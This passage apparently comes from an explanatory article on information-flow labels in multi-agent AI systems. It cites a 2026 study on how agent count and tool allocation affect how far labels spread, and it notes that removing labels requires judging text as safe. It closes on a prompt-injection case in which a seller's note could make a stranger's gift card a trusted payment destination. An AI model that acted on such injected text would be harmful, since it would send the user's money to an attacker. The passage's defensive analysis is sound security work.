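A developer can also design the system to limit how far labels spread, for instance by giving each agent fewer tools. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) varied the size and layout of simulated systems and found that the number of agents and the allocation of tools strongly affected the spread. No design prevented the loss entirely, and the paper concludes that systems also need a way to remove labels. A person or a model must then decide whether a text is safe, and if the text is the seller's note, a wrong decision makes the stranger's gift card a trusted destination.
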